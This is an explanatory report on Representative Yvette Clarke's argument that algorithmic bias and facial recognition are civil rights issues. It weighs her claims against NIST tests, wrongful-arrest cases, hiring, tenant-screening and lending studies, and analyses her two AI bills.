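# Yvette Clarke's civil rights case for regulating algorithms and facial recognition

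## Why does Yvette Clarke call bias in AI a civil rights issue?

Yvette Clarke is a Democratic US representative from Brooklyn, New York. She argues that software now makes some of the most important decisions in people's lives, such as who gets a job, a loan or a lease, and that it too often treats Black people and other marginalized groups unfairly. She has sponsored bills that would make large companies test this software for bias, and others that would restrict facial recognition.

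An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, a decision about a person. Algorithmic bias is a pattern in which such a system's errors or unfavourable results affect one group more than another without good reason. Much of the dispute is about what counts as a good reason. A lender that turns down people who can't afford a loan may well turn down more of one group than of another, and people who agree on the numbers can still disagree about whether the reason was good.

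### Clarke's place in Congress

Clarke has served in the House since 2007. Her district, New York's Ninth, covers central and south Brooklyn. She is a senior member of the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose responsibilities include consumer protection, and the ranking member (the minority party's lead member) of its Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations. In 2024 she also sat on the House Bipartisan Task Force on AI.

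Her most prominent post is chair of the Congressional Black Caucus, the organization of Black members of Congress. The caucus chose her as its 29th chair for a two-year term, according to Our Time Press' *Brooklyn's Yvette D. Clarke Elected Chair of Congressional Black Caucus*. On 2 December 2026, the caucus elected Troy Carter of Louisiana to succeed her in January, as MaGee reported in *Troy Carter Elected To Lead Congressional Black Caucus Into New Era* (2026).

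The November 2026 elections also affect her committee post. Democrats take control of the House in January, according to KSL's *Democrats elect historic leadership team as they prepare to take House majority* (2026), so a Republican will become ranking member. Ranking members often become chair when their party wins the majority, but not automatically. Clarke made all the statements below between 2023 and 2025, when Republicans controlled the House. She could introduce bills and question witnesses, but she had little say over whether a bill got a vote.

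### How software can discriminate without knowing anyone's race

To see the mechanism Clarke worries about, suppose a bank has 2,000 old loan applications, half from a postcode called East and half from one called West. In East, 800 of the 1,000 applicants were Black and 200 were white. In West, 100 were Black and 900 were white. All the applicants had similar finances and were equally likely to repay, but the bank's loan officers approved 70% of the white applicants and only 40% of the Black ones.

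The bank now wants software to do the officers' job. Its engineers delete the column that records race and fit a model to predict officers' decisions from the remaining data. Since the applicants' finances look alike, only the postcode helps predict those decisions. Officers approved 46% of applications from East and 67% of those from West, so the model gives every applicant from East a score of 46 and everyone from West a score of 67. The bank approves anyone who scores above 50.

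If the next 2,000 applicants resemble the last, the software rejects everyone in East and approves everyone in West, so it approves 11% of Black applicants and 82% of white ones. The gap between the two groups was 30 percentage points when officers made the decisions. The software widens it to 71, even though it has no data on race. Postcode has become a proxy for race, meaning a piece of data that stands in for another because the two go together. The cutoff then turns a moderate difference in scores into rejection for everyone in East and approval for everyone in West. White applicants in East are rejected too, which is typical of proxies.

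Real systems use many more columns. Accurate data on income and debt can make the result fairer, but some of the added columns can also act as further proxies. A more careful bank would train its model on who repaid rather than whom the officers liked. That would remove the most direct copying of the officers' preferences, but the bank only has repayment data for people the officers approved.

Federal agencies described the same mechanism in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). They warned that datasets can incorporate historical bias, and that systems can correlate other data with "protected classes", the groups, such as races and sexes, that discrimination law covers. They said the same harm can also arise when datasets under-represent some people, or when developers misjudge where and on whom a customer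 will use their product.

The bank example also shows why the legal doctrine of disparate impact matters so much here. Under this doctrine, a practice that is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful unless it is justified. The old loan officers treated Black applicants worse because they were Black, but after the switch it may be impossible to find anyone at the bank who intended to discriminate. The bank's rule uses only a score, yet it turns down 89% of Black applicants and 18% of white ones. The bank would therefore have to justify the rule, and it would struggle to do so because people in East repay just as reliably as people in West.

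Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she wrote that any screening device, whether a paper test or a program that scores résumés, should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. She also wrote that the Trump administration is attacking the doctrine. If the administration succeeds, rejected applicants will have to rely much more on proof of intent, which software makes hard to find.

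### From software to civil rights

Clarke's argument begins with the shift of decisions from people to AI systems. In a release dated 19 September, she objected that corporations "choose to offload the final decision to AI systems" in the most sensitive areas of people's lives (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2025). The release covered housing, employment, credit and education. MeriTalk's report on her 2024 keynote speech gave a longer list that included insurance, healthcare and policing.

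Software doesn't always make the "final decision", since in many firms a recruiter or loan officer still signs off on its recommendations. But the argument still holds in those cases, because a recruiter is unlikely to read an application that the software ranks 900th out of 1,000.

"Every algorithm has an author and every bias has an origin," Clarke said on 21 September 2023, in a release from the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2023). The line works best as a claim about responsibility, that a company can't excuse a result by saying that the computer produced it. Nobody at the invented bank wrote a rule against people from East, so the first half of the quote fits the bank badly if taken literally. But people there picked the records, decided to imitate the officers, and set the cutoff at 50, and they could have made any of those choices differently.

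Clarke's allies put more weight on who builds the tools. In December 2025 she appeared with Damon Hewitt, head of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, at the reintroduction of the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill first put forward by Senator Ed Markey. According to theGrio's *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans and others*, Hewitt said that the data reflect generations of discrimination and redlining, the old practice of refusing loans in Black neighbourhoods. He added that the teams building the tools don't reflect the communities the tools affect. His point about data seems stronger. A more diverse team with the same records and the same cutoff would have built the same model, unless someone on it thought to compare approvals by race. Such a team could notice the disparity in testing, but a rule requiring the comparison might reveal it whoever is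 on the team.

Clarke describes the harm somewhat inconsistently. In the 2025 release, she spoke of people suffering because "an unthinking algorithm arbitrarily found them unworthy". An arbitrary error can affect anyone, whereas the bank's model turned down applicants from one neighbourhood every time. Both are fair complaints, but only a pattern of harm to a group is a civil rights complaint in the usual sense.

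Secrecy is another reason. In the keynote, Clarke said that people have little insight into how these systems reach decisions about them. She was speaking to the Center for Civil Rights and Technology, which *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026) describes as a hub for advocacy, education and research that the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its education fund launched in September 2023. At the December 2025 event, Representative Summer Lee gave the example of a single mother with steady work who applies for housing and is turned down by an algorithm, with no landlord to talk to and nobody who can explain why. Burrows warns that sometimes even the employer cannot adequately explain a rejection.

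A disparate impact claim depends on a pattern across many people, but each applicant sees only her own refusal. An applicant in East whom the bank refuses has no way to know that it also refused 89% of Black applicants. The bank could have found out, but it deleted the race data it would need. Deleting that data left the bias in place and made it harder to see. The point is weaker for loans than for jobs, because American lenders must already give applicants a reason for a refusal, though applicants still don't learn from it how others fared.

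"No longer can lines of code remain exempt from our anti-discrimination laws," Clarke said in 2023. It is doubtful that code was legally exempt, because the agencies behind the 2024 joint statement held that existing law already covers automated systems. Her claim is easier to defend as a description of practice, since a right to equal treatment does little for someone who can't discover that she was treated unequally, and a company that never checks its software has nothing to disclose. Clarke concludes that Congress has to legislate, and by December 2025 she was calling "any inaction from this point forward" totally unacceptable.

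Clarke calls bias in AI a civil rights issue, rather than one of consumer protection or product safety, mostly because it affects decisions about jobs, housing and credit, areas where Congress outlawed discrimination in the 1960s and 1970s. She presents biased software as a way for the old exclusions to return. "Bias in AI is the civil rights issue of our time," she said in the 2024 keynote, and she warned against entrenching past harms in future technology.

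She made the same case to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation on 11 September 2024. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bias Is Civil Rights Issue of Our Time, Black Lawmaker Says* (2024) quotes her saying that Black Americans need to be able to trust the outcome when they apply for a bank loan, look for work "or even enter our own homes". She repeated the line almost word for word in December 2025, and theGrio's report includes the end of the sentence, about the fear of being refused "on the basis of algorithmic bias".

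The third item in that line, homes, differs from the other two. Loans and jobs go to people who score well, and bias enters through the records and proxies used for scoring. A door that opens by facial recognition checks who a person is, and the software may be biased by making more mistakes with some faces than with others. A separate bill, on facial recognition in public housing, addresses Clarke's concern about homes. A remedy for one of these problems won't necessarily help with the other.

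### Innovation, and Clarke's other worries about AI

Clarke has two different answers to the standard objection that regulation slows down useful technology. In the 2025 release, she said that making safety, inclusion and equity priorities need not stifle innovation. That is a prediction about costs, and it could be wrong, since a testing rule that a large bank could easily afford might ruin a small software firm. She gave no figures to support the claim in the release or when she repeated it at a hearing two months later.

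Clarke gave her other answer in the 2024 keynote: "Technology cannot be innovative if it's leaving behind the marginalized." This is a view about which technology deserves to be called progress, so no cost estimate could refute it. It will not persuade someone who thinks a tool can be both new and unfair.

Discrimination is also only one of Clarke's concerns about AI. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, written for the hearing on chatbots on 18 November 2025, Clarke (2025) granted that chatbots are useful before turning to the risks. She mentioned her bill on automated decisions first, in a short passage about transparency and accountability, then moved on to misinformation, which she said chatbots take "to a whole new level". She spent longest on companion bots, describing young users who grow dependent on them, the delusions that some people now call "AI psychosis", and users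 in crisis who killed themselves after long exchanges with a chatbot. The words "bias" and "discrimination" don't appear in the statement.

That means little, since the hearing was about chatbots and she was appealing for bipartisan work. But the 2024 speeches have a similar mix of concerns. In the keynote she also asked for laws against deepfakes, and in her remarks to the caucus foundation she described a cloned voice on the phone that sounds like somebody's mother. These worries all involve trust and a suspicion of companies that vouch for their own products, and her case on bias rests on the same suspicion. At the hearing she urged Congress to fund the agencies that oversee these companies and to stop taking the companies at their word about safety.

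### Fact and principle

Like other politicians, Clarke tends to mix factual and moral claims, which need different tests. She says that companies are handing important decisions to algorithms and that the people affected can't find out why a decision went against them. Both claims are factual, and either could be true of hiring but false of lending. Her claim that the systems are "too often" biased is also factual, but it depends on how often bias would be acceptable, which she doesn't say.

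Clarke holds that Americans keep the same civil liberties online as anywhere else, and that people's rights deserve at least as much attention as technological progress. Measurement can't settle these principles, and few of her opponents would reject the first outright. The main disagreement is over whether the principles justify a new law. Equal treatment is a reason to legislate only if software is violating it and existing rules fail to catch the violation.

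Clarke also holds software to the standard of equal treatment but says little about how it compares with the people it replaces. The invented bank's officers were already approving 70% of white applicants and 40% of Black ones, so scrapping the software would only restore a smaller injustice. A model built to predict repayment might have done better than both the officers and the software. This doesn't defeat her case, because she is asking for tests and disclosure, not an end to automated decisions. But evidence that a system is biased does not by itself show that people were better off before it.

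Calling bias in AI "the civil rights issue of our time" ranks it above other civil rights issues, and the caucus Clarke chairs may not share that ranking. MaGee lists Carter's priorities as health care, housing, voting rights and holding the Trump administration to account, and AI is not among them. After his election, Carter spoke about *Louisiana v. Callais*, the 2026 Supreme Court decision that weakened a key part of the Voting Rights Act. Clarke's argument doesn't depend on the ranking, though. If a bank's software turns people down because of where Black families live, that is a civil rights problem even if voting rights are more urgent.

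## How well does the evidence support her claims of bias?

Clarke says automated systems are "too often" biased. The evidence for this is strongest for facial recognition, which a federal agency has tested for years. Many products make more mistakes with some groups than with others, although the best do much better. Outsiders can rarely test the software that employers, landlords and lenders use, so the evidence there comes mostly from lawsuits and from experiments on general-purpose language models. One of the better studies of lending suggests that automation helped Black borrowers.

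### How facial recognition makes mistakes

Facial recognition software turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person. One-to-one matching compares a face with a single stored photograph, as a phone does before it unlocks. A one-to-many search compares a face with a whole database, as police do to identify someone on a security camera.

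Facial recognition software makes a false match when it treats two people as the same person, and a miss when it fails to connect two photographs of one person. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but causes more misses. At a locked door, a miss keeps a resident out, usually until a second try works, and a false match lets a stranger in. In a police search, a miss helps the culprit, while a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

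False matches are a bigger problem in one-to-many searches because every face in the database is another chance for an error. In an invented example, police search a database of 10,000 faces for a person who isn't in it. The chance of a false match with any given face is 1 in 100,000 if that person belongs to group A and 1 in 10,000 if they belong to group B. Across 10,000 faces, that gives an average of 0.1 false matches per search for group A and 1 for group B. About 10% of searches for people in group A will name at least one innocent person, compared with 63% for group B.

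The general formula for the chance of at least one false match in a search is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate and N is the number of faces in the database. It appears in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that runs the main public tests. Some search software doesn't follow the formula, because its false alarms stay roughly constant as the database grows.

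The make-up of the database also matters. NIST found that software is generally at least ten times as likely to confuse people who share a sex and region of birth as people who differ in either. If a police database contains a disproportionate number of Black men, an innocent Black man has more faces he could be mistaken for, even if the software distinguishes Black men from one another as well as it does white men.

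### NIST's findings from 2019 to 2025

Most claims about biased facial recognition are based on *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). For this study, NIST researchers ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, drawn from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

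In the application photographs, false matches were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs explains much of the gap. In the American mugshots, false match rates were highest for American Indians and were also raised for Black and Asian people. Women had more false matches than men, though sex mattered less than race. One-to-many searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots also gave more false matches for Black women, according to NIST's summary, reposted in Price (2019), *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*.

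The same study contains the best evidence against a sweeping version of Clarke's claim. Grother and colleagues could detect no gap in false matches in the highly accurate one-to-many algorithms that some developers had submitted. They also complained that much of the public debate relied on two studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task from identifying the person.

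The software has improved a great deal since then. In *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from June 2026, Patrick Grother describes hiding his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people. Algorithms found it using a 2014 photograph of him in full profile. That is progress on missed matches, but the gaps that worried people in 2019 were mostly in false matches.

Those gaps have narrowed for some products but not disappeared. In its December 2025 guide, NIST describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but says they generally produce more false matches for African and Asian faces and for women, though some developers have tackled the problem since 2019. Women born in West Africa have a false match rate about 4 times that of women born in Eastern Europe with one algorithm in the guide, and about 60 times with another. Both figures adjust for the number of people from each group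 in the database. NIST uses country of birth because its files lack detailed data on ethnicity, so the ratios for Black Americans could be different.

### Do the best systems answer the charge?

The industry replies that critics judge the technology by its worst examples. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that the most accurate systems in the 2019 study had "undetectable" differences and that key government programs use the most accurate technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made much the same argument in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020). The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised a top-tier fairness result for false matches in NIST's one-to-many test and first place in searches of 12 million mugshots.

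This is a good argument against the idea that facial recognition must be biased. The Security Industry Association (2020) also made the weaker argument that only 4 of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. One percent is a low error rate for unlocking a phone, but a search of 10,000 faces at that rate would return about 100 innocent people. An operator could raise the threshold for a match, but the search would then miss more of the people it is meant to find.

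Critics of the tests say that NIST's photographs are much better than those from a ceiling camera in a shop. NIST agrees but notes that false match gaps appear even with good photographs, and that bad ones may widen or narrow the gaps depending on the algorithm. Poor photography has a clearer effect on misses. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that the miss rate rises when dark skin gets too little light or when the camera isn't adjusted for very tall or short people. Grother adds that very low-resolution images can produce high similarity scores between strangers, so a blurry photograph can cause a false match rather than a miss.

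The more basic problem is that the system an organization buys may be old or badly set up, and NIST's scores for the best algorithms don't help the people it misidentifies. The drugstore chain Rite Aid, for example, used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and false matches led staff to confront customers and, in one case, search an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) recounts that the regulators noted higher false match rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

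### Wrongful arrests

As of June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. The count comes from the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026), which announced a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, who was arrested over a crime in a city he had never visited. Other counts are lower, and the Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine in March. All of these are minimums, since people who plead guilty or never learn about the search won't be counted. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police run.

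Most of the people on these lists are Black. In August 2025, when the public total was ten, nine of them were Black, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. Dillon is white, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

The software bias in NIST's figures may partly explain this pattern, but police searches often work differently from the searches in my invented example above.

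Many departments set no threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, every time. If the culprit isn't in the database, all 50 are innocent, whatever their race. Grother and colleagues call differences between groups in the software's false match rate "immaterial" in this setting, because the result depends on how well a person reviews the list. People are bad at comparing strangers' faces, especially when they are tired, untrained or looking at an unfamiliar group.

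The racial pattern could therefore come from the software, the reviewers, or whom police search for and whose photographs they hold. Fifteen cases are too few to separate these causes. For Clarke's purposes, the harm is the same whatever the cause, but better software would fix only part of it.

Many of the cases involved careless police work. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed a suspect who wasn't pregnant. ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance* reports at least seven cases in which officers put the person the software had identified into a photo lineup with people who looked less like the suspect, and the witness chose the software's pick. These lineups seemed to provide independent evidence, but they mostly repeated the software's mistake.

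Courts are beginning to respond to arrests based on face matches. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against a detective who allegedly relied on a face match alone to arrest him for check fraud. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Angela Lipps is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million after US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

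### Hiring

*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how five language models scored about 361,000 résumés. The researchers randomly gave each résumé a name that signaled the applicant's race and sex, so differences in average scores had to come from the names. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, and gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cutoff, the differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

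That is roughly the gap that human recruiters produce. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to big companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The comparison is loose, because getting a reply is different from getting a job, but it gives little reason to think the models were much more biased than people. The result for women is also evidence against the idea that software simply repeats every old prejudice. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are now well out of date, and an employer's screening tool may work quite differently.

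In the leading court case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its platform. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let his disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday denies discriminating. The 2025 order did not decide whether the software is biased, and it covered age rather than race, so it offers little support for Clarke's argument about Black applicants.

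### Tenant screening

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score of 324 and recommended declining her. She and another applicant sued in 2022, arguing that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored the voucher, which pays much of the rent, and that this disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic applicants.

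The argument closely resembles the bank example. Credit history can stand in for race, and it poorly predicts whether a landlord will get paid when the government covers much of the rent. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a federal judge gave final approval in November 2024. For five years the company must withhold its score in certain cases, including those of applicants with vouchers, and have an outside body validate any replacement.

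Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the score was discriminatory. The case shows one way a tenant score could plausibly be unfair, and that the company was willing to change its product. It provides little evidence of how common the problem is among other screening companies.

### Credit

Language models can also treat borrowers unequally. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) gave models real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's stated race and credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. Telling the models to avoid bias largely removed the approval gap. The experiment shows the risk of using chatbots carelessly, but it does not measure current lending, since American law forbids lenders to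 base decisions on race.

The evidence against Clarke's claims comes from actual loans. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small businesses during the pandemic. Black-owned firms got their loans disproportionately from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. Automation seems to have reduced the effect of loan officers' prejudice by taking the decision away from them, and it also made small loans cheaper to handle.

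The government guaranteed the loans in this study, so lenders didn't need to predict who would repay. The software mainly processed paperwork, which left it much less exposed to bias in old credit records than the invented bank's model was. Automation can plainly reduce discrimination, but the study doesn't show whether an ordinary credit score would.

### Which claims hold up

Strong evidence supports Clarke's claim that software can treat groups unequally without anyone intending it. The NIST tests show this in many facial recognition algorithms, and the résumé and mortgage experiments show it in several language models. It is also well established that police have jailed innocent people after false matches, and most of those in the publicly known cases were Black.

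Her claim is too broad if it means that facial recognition in general is biased, because the gap between demographic groups ranges from undetectable to very large depending on the product. Claims about language models need the same caution, because changing the model or even its instructions can change the result.

The evidence is weakest on how often the tools now in use by employers, landlords and lenders discriminate, and on whether they discriminate more than the people they replace. Companies hold most of the data needed to find out. That is a reason to make them test their systems, as Clarke proposes, but it isn't evidence that the systems would fail the tests.

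## What would her bills on algorithmic decisions change?

Clarke has two main bills on algorithmic decisions. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would make large companies test the software they use for important decisions and report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. It would not forbid biased software, but the AI Civil Rights Act would do so and let people sue. Neither bill has left committee, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

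### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Clarke introduced the first version in April 2019 with Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker. Wyden's office described it in *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019) as a bill to make companies "study and fix" flawed algorithms. Clarke also said the goal was to fix problems and not just assess them, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats want feds to target the 'black box' of AI bias* (2019). She chose the FTC because it "has the finger on the pulse of what's happening to consumers".

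The 2019 bill required fairly limited assessments. Companies would have had to describe a high-risk system, weigh its costs and benefits, and explain how they had reduced privacy and security risks, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019). They would have had to consult outside experts or auditors only "if reasonably possible", according to Jones Day's *Proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019), and could have kept the results secret.

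The sponsors revised the bill after talking to dozens of experts and advocates, according to the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2022). The 2022 version defined more clearly which companies and algorithms it covered, and added provisions for a public database and 75 more FTC staff. The staffing figure hasn't changed since, though companies now use far more AI. The 2025 version would put at least 50 of the new staff in a new Bureau of Technology and 25 in enforcement.

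That version, H.R. 5511, covers companies with more than $50 million in average annual revenue, more than $250 million in equity value, or data on more than a million people, according to Legisletter's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*. It also covers smaller vendors that build software for those companies and have more than $5 million in revenue or $25 million in equity. The bill applies to decisions about education, jobs, utilities, family planning, finance, healthcare, housing and legal services, according to Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*.

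The bill leaves a large gap because it covers only companies under the FTC's ordinary jurisdiction, which excludes banks and police departments. The invented bank that rejected everyone in East would therefore not have to test its model, but an online mortgage company would. This is awkward for Clarke, who often uses the example of a Black applicant for a bank loan.

Wyden's Senate companion bill, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), differs slightly in wording from the House bill but would impose the same main duties. A company introducing new software would first examine the process the software replaces, including any known harms. It would then test how well the software works, both in trials and in real use, and whether it performs worse for people of a particular race, sex, age or other group. A company that lacks data on race could estimate it from ZIP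 codes, so the invented bank could use the same data that caused its problem to detect it.

The company would also document where its data came from, consult employees and affected communities where possible, and check whether people can opt out or appeal. It would have to try to remove or reduce any likely serious harm it found, and to record a compelling, nondiscriminatory reason if it left the harm in place. Most of the testing duties apply only "to the extent possible", and a company can explain why a duty was infeasible instead of carrying it out.

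The company keeps the full assessment. It sends the FTC a summary before the software goes into use and another every year, including any differences in performance between groups. The public database must list the company's name, the decision, the data sources, the types of performance measure and a link to any appeals page, but it doesn't have to include the results for each group. A tenant could therefore learn that a landlord uses a score without learning whether the score is biased.

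The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the rules, and individuals could not sue under them. A company would break the law by failing to assess its software or try to fix problems, but not simply by using software that turned out to be biased. The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years later, so companies might have about four years to comply.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

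Senator Ed Markey introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024*, and Clarke introduced a House version, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (H.R. 6356), on 2 December 2025. Her bill would bar companies from selling or using an algorithm that causes an unjustified disparate impact in an important decision. To justify a disparate impact, a company would have to show that the practice causing it is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. Even then, the practice would be illegal if an alternative could serve that interest with less disparate impact.

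The hypothetical bank's postcode rule would fail this test at the first step. The bill would also cover the bank, because it extends the FTC's powers to banks, nonprofits and airlines for this purpose. It sets no minimum company size.

Its list of decisions is longer too, and includes insurance, elections, immigration and law enforcement. But the duties on users apply only to those who use an algorithm for a "commercial act", which probably excludes police searches. A company that makes a facial recognition system for the police would have to evaluate it, but a police department that runs the system without a threshold and trusts its results probably would not.

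The bill requires an independent audit only if a company's own first check finds a problem. Before release, the developer and the business using the software each judge whether it could plausibly cause harm. A company that decides it could must hire an auditor who has no other financial tie to the company, while one that decides it couldn't just sends the FTC an explanation. The business using the software repeats the check every year, and needs an auditor only if it finds that the software did cause harm.

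This is a weak point, because a firm that never looks at its results by race can honestly report that it found nothing. The FTC would have two years to specify what the first check must consider, and the check's effectiveness would depend heavily on those rules. A careless check would still be risky for the firm, since the ban on discrimination would apply whatever the firm concluded.

Full audits would go to the FTC, which would publish them without personal data and could also remove trade secrets. The FTC could hire up to 500 more people for the work, compared with 75 under the other bill.

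Under the bill, someone who wins a lawsuit could receive the greater of three times their damages or $15,000 per violation, and possibly punitive damages. A state attorney general could seek the greater of $15,000 per violation or 4% of the company's average annual revenue. For a company with average annual revenue of $200 million, that means at least $8 million. The bill would also void contract terms that force people into private arbitration or stop them from suing as a group.

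### A rejected tenant under each bill

Suppose a landlord rejects a Black woman with a housing voucher because old debts gave her a low screening score, much as in the SafeRent case. Existing credit reporting law requires the landlord to tell her that a screening report counted against her and who supplied it. She can get a copy and correct any mistakes, but if the debts are real, there is nothing to correct.

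Under the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a landlord with 20 apartments would be too small to have any duties. The screening company would be covered if it had records on more than a million people. It would have to test its score for racial differences, report any it found to the FTC and try to reduce any serious harm. If those efforts worked, the woman might get the apartment without knowing the law had helped her. If they didn't, she could look the company up in the public database and follow the link to its appeals page, if it had one, but the bill would not give her a right to appeal.

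The AI Civil Rights Act would do more for her after the rejection. She would be entitled to a notice of no more than 500 words about the algorithm and her rights, though in some cases it might appear only on a website. She might be able to appeal to a human, in circumstances the FTC would define. She still might not learn why the software scored her badly, because the bill only orders a study of whether companies should have to give explanations.

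But she could sue, and a published audit might give her evidence of a pattern, which rejected applicants usually lack. She would first have to notify the FTC and her state's attorney general, who would have 60 days to decide whether to join the case. She might not need to prove anything about race, because the bill also bans discrimination based on source of income. Federal housing law has no such general protection, so this would be a change for people with vouchers.

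She could still lose, because the score would be legal if the landlord showed that credit history predicts missed rent even among tenants with vouchers, and if no fairer measure worked as well.

### Is a new law needed?

Anti-discrimination laws do apply to code used in housing and employment decisions, contrary to Clarke's 2023 claim that code was exempt. The agencies said so in their joint statement of April 2024, and the lawsuits against SafeRent and Workday went forward under laws that Congress passed long before anyone sold such software.

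She is closer to the truth about education and healthcare. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that forbids racial discrimination by schools, hospitals and others that receive federal money. A student rejected by a racially skewed admissions algorithm would therefore struggle to bring a case unless she could show intentional discrimination. But the student would face the same obstacle if an admissions officer had rejected her, so the law gives algorithms no special exemption.

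Her argument about secrecy is better, and it has grown stronger because the government has become less willing to investigate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give lower priority to enforcement against disparate impact. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so tenants and workers can still sue. But a rejected applicant, unlike an agency, can't demand a company's records for thousands of applicants before filing a lawsuit.

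This strengthens the case for the AI Civil Rights Act more than for the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The Algorithmic Accountability Act relies on the FTC to write its rules, and commissioners who shared the president's view could write very weak ones. State attorneys general could enforce those rules but couldn't make them stricter. The AI Civil Rights Act would let individuals sue, which is a better safeguard when the federal government is unwilling to act.

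### Objections to the bills

The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) called it counterproductive to cover only automated decisions rather than any decision with a high risk of harm. The think tank was writing about the first version of the bill, but the objection still applies. A landlord who stopped using software and relied on his instincts would avoid the assessments, even if his instincts were worse. This matters because automation seems to have helped Black-owned firms in the study of pandemic loans.

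Wyden argued in 2022 that rejecting a tenant for the color of her skin is plainly illegal, and that using a flawed algorithm with the same result is "just as bad". That is a good argument for holding people and software to the same standard, but the bill would require tests only of software. I think the sponsors could better defend the bill by pointing out that software is much easier to test. A company can run the same 1,000 applications through it twice with different names, which it can't do with a loan officer. The duty to record the known harms of the old process would also help to show when software is an improvement.

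The burden of compliance is a bigger problem for the AI Civil Rights Act. The landlord with 20 apartments would have to evaluate the screening software, consult the people it affects, publish disclosures and repeat the check every year. He could use the vendor's report for much of this, but he might reasonably decide that the software wasn't worth the trouble. Clarke's usual answer, that fairness need not stifle innovation, is more plausible for the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which exempts most small firms and directs the FTC to consider the administrative burden.

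The standards are also vague. Suppose 30% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B would fall behind on their rent. A score that predicted this perfectly would still reject applicants from group A at 1.5 times the rate of group B. The Algorithmic Accountability Act requires an evaluation of "differential performance" but doesn't specify whether that gap counts. The AI Civil Rights Act is clearer because the company would have to justify the gap, and accurate prediction of missed rent would probably be a good justification.

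Trump argued in a 2025 order that disparate impact law all but forces businesses to balance their results by race to avoid ruinous lawsuits. The Supreme Court raised a milder version of this concern in 2015, when it allowed disparate impact claims in housing but warned that without proper limits they could lead to numerical quotas.

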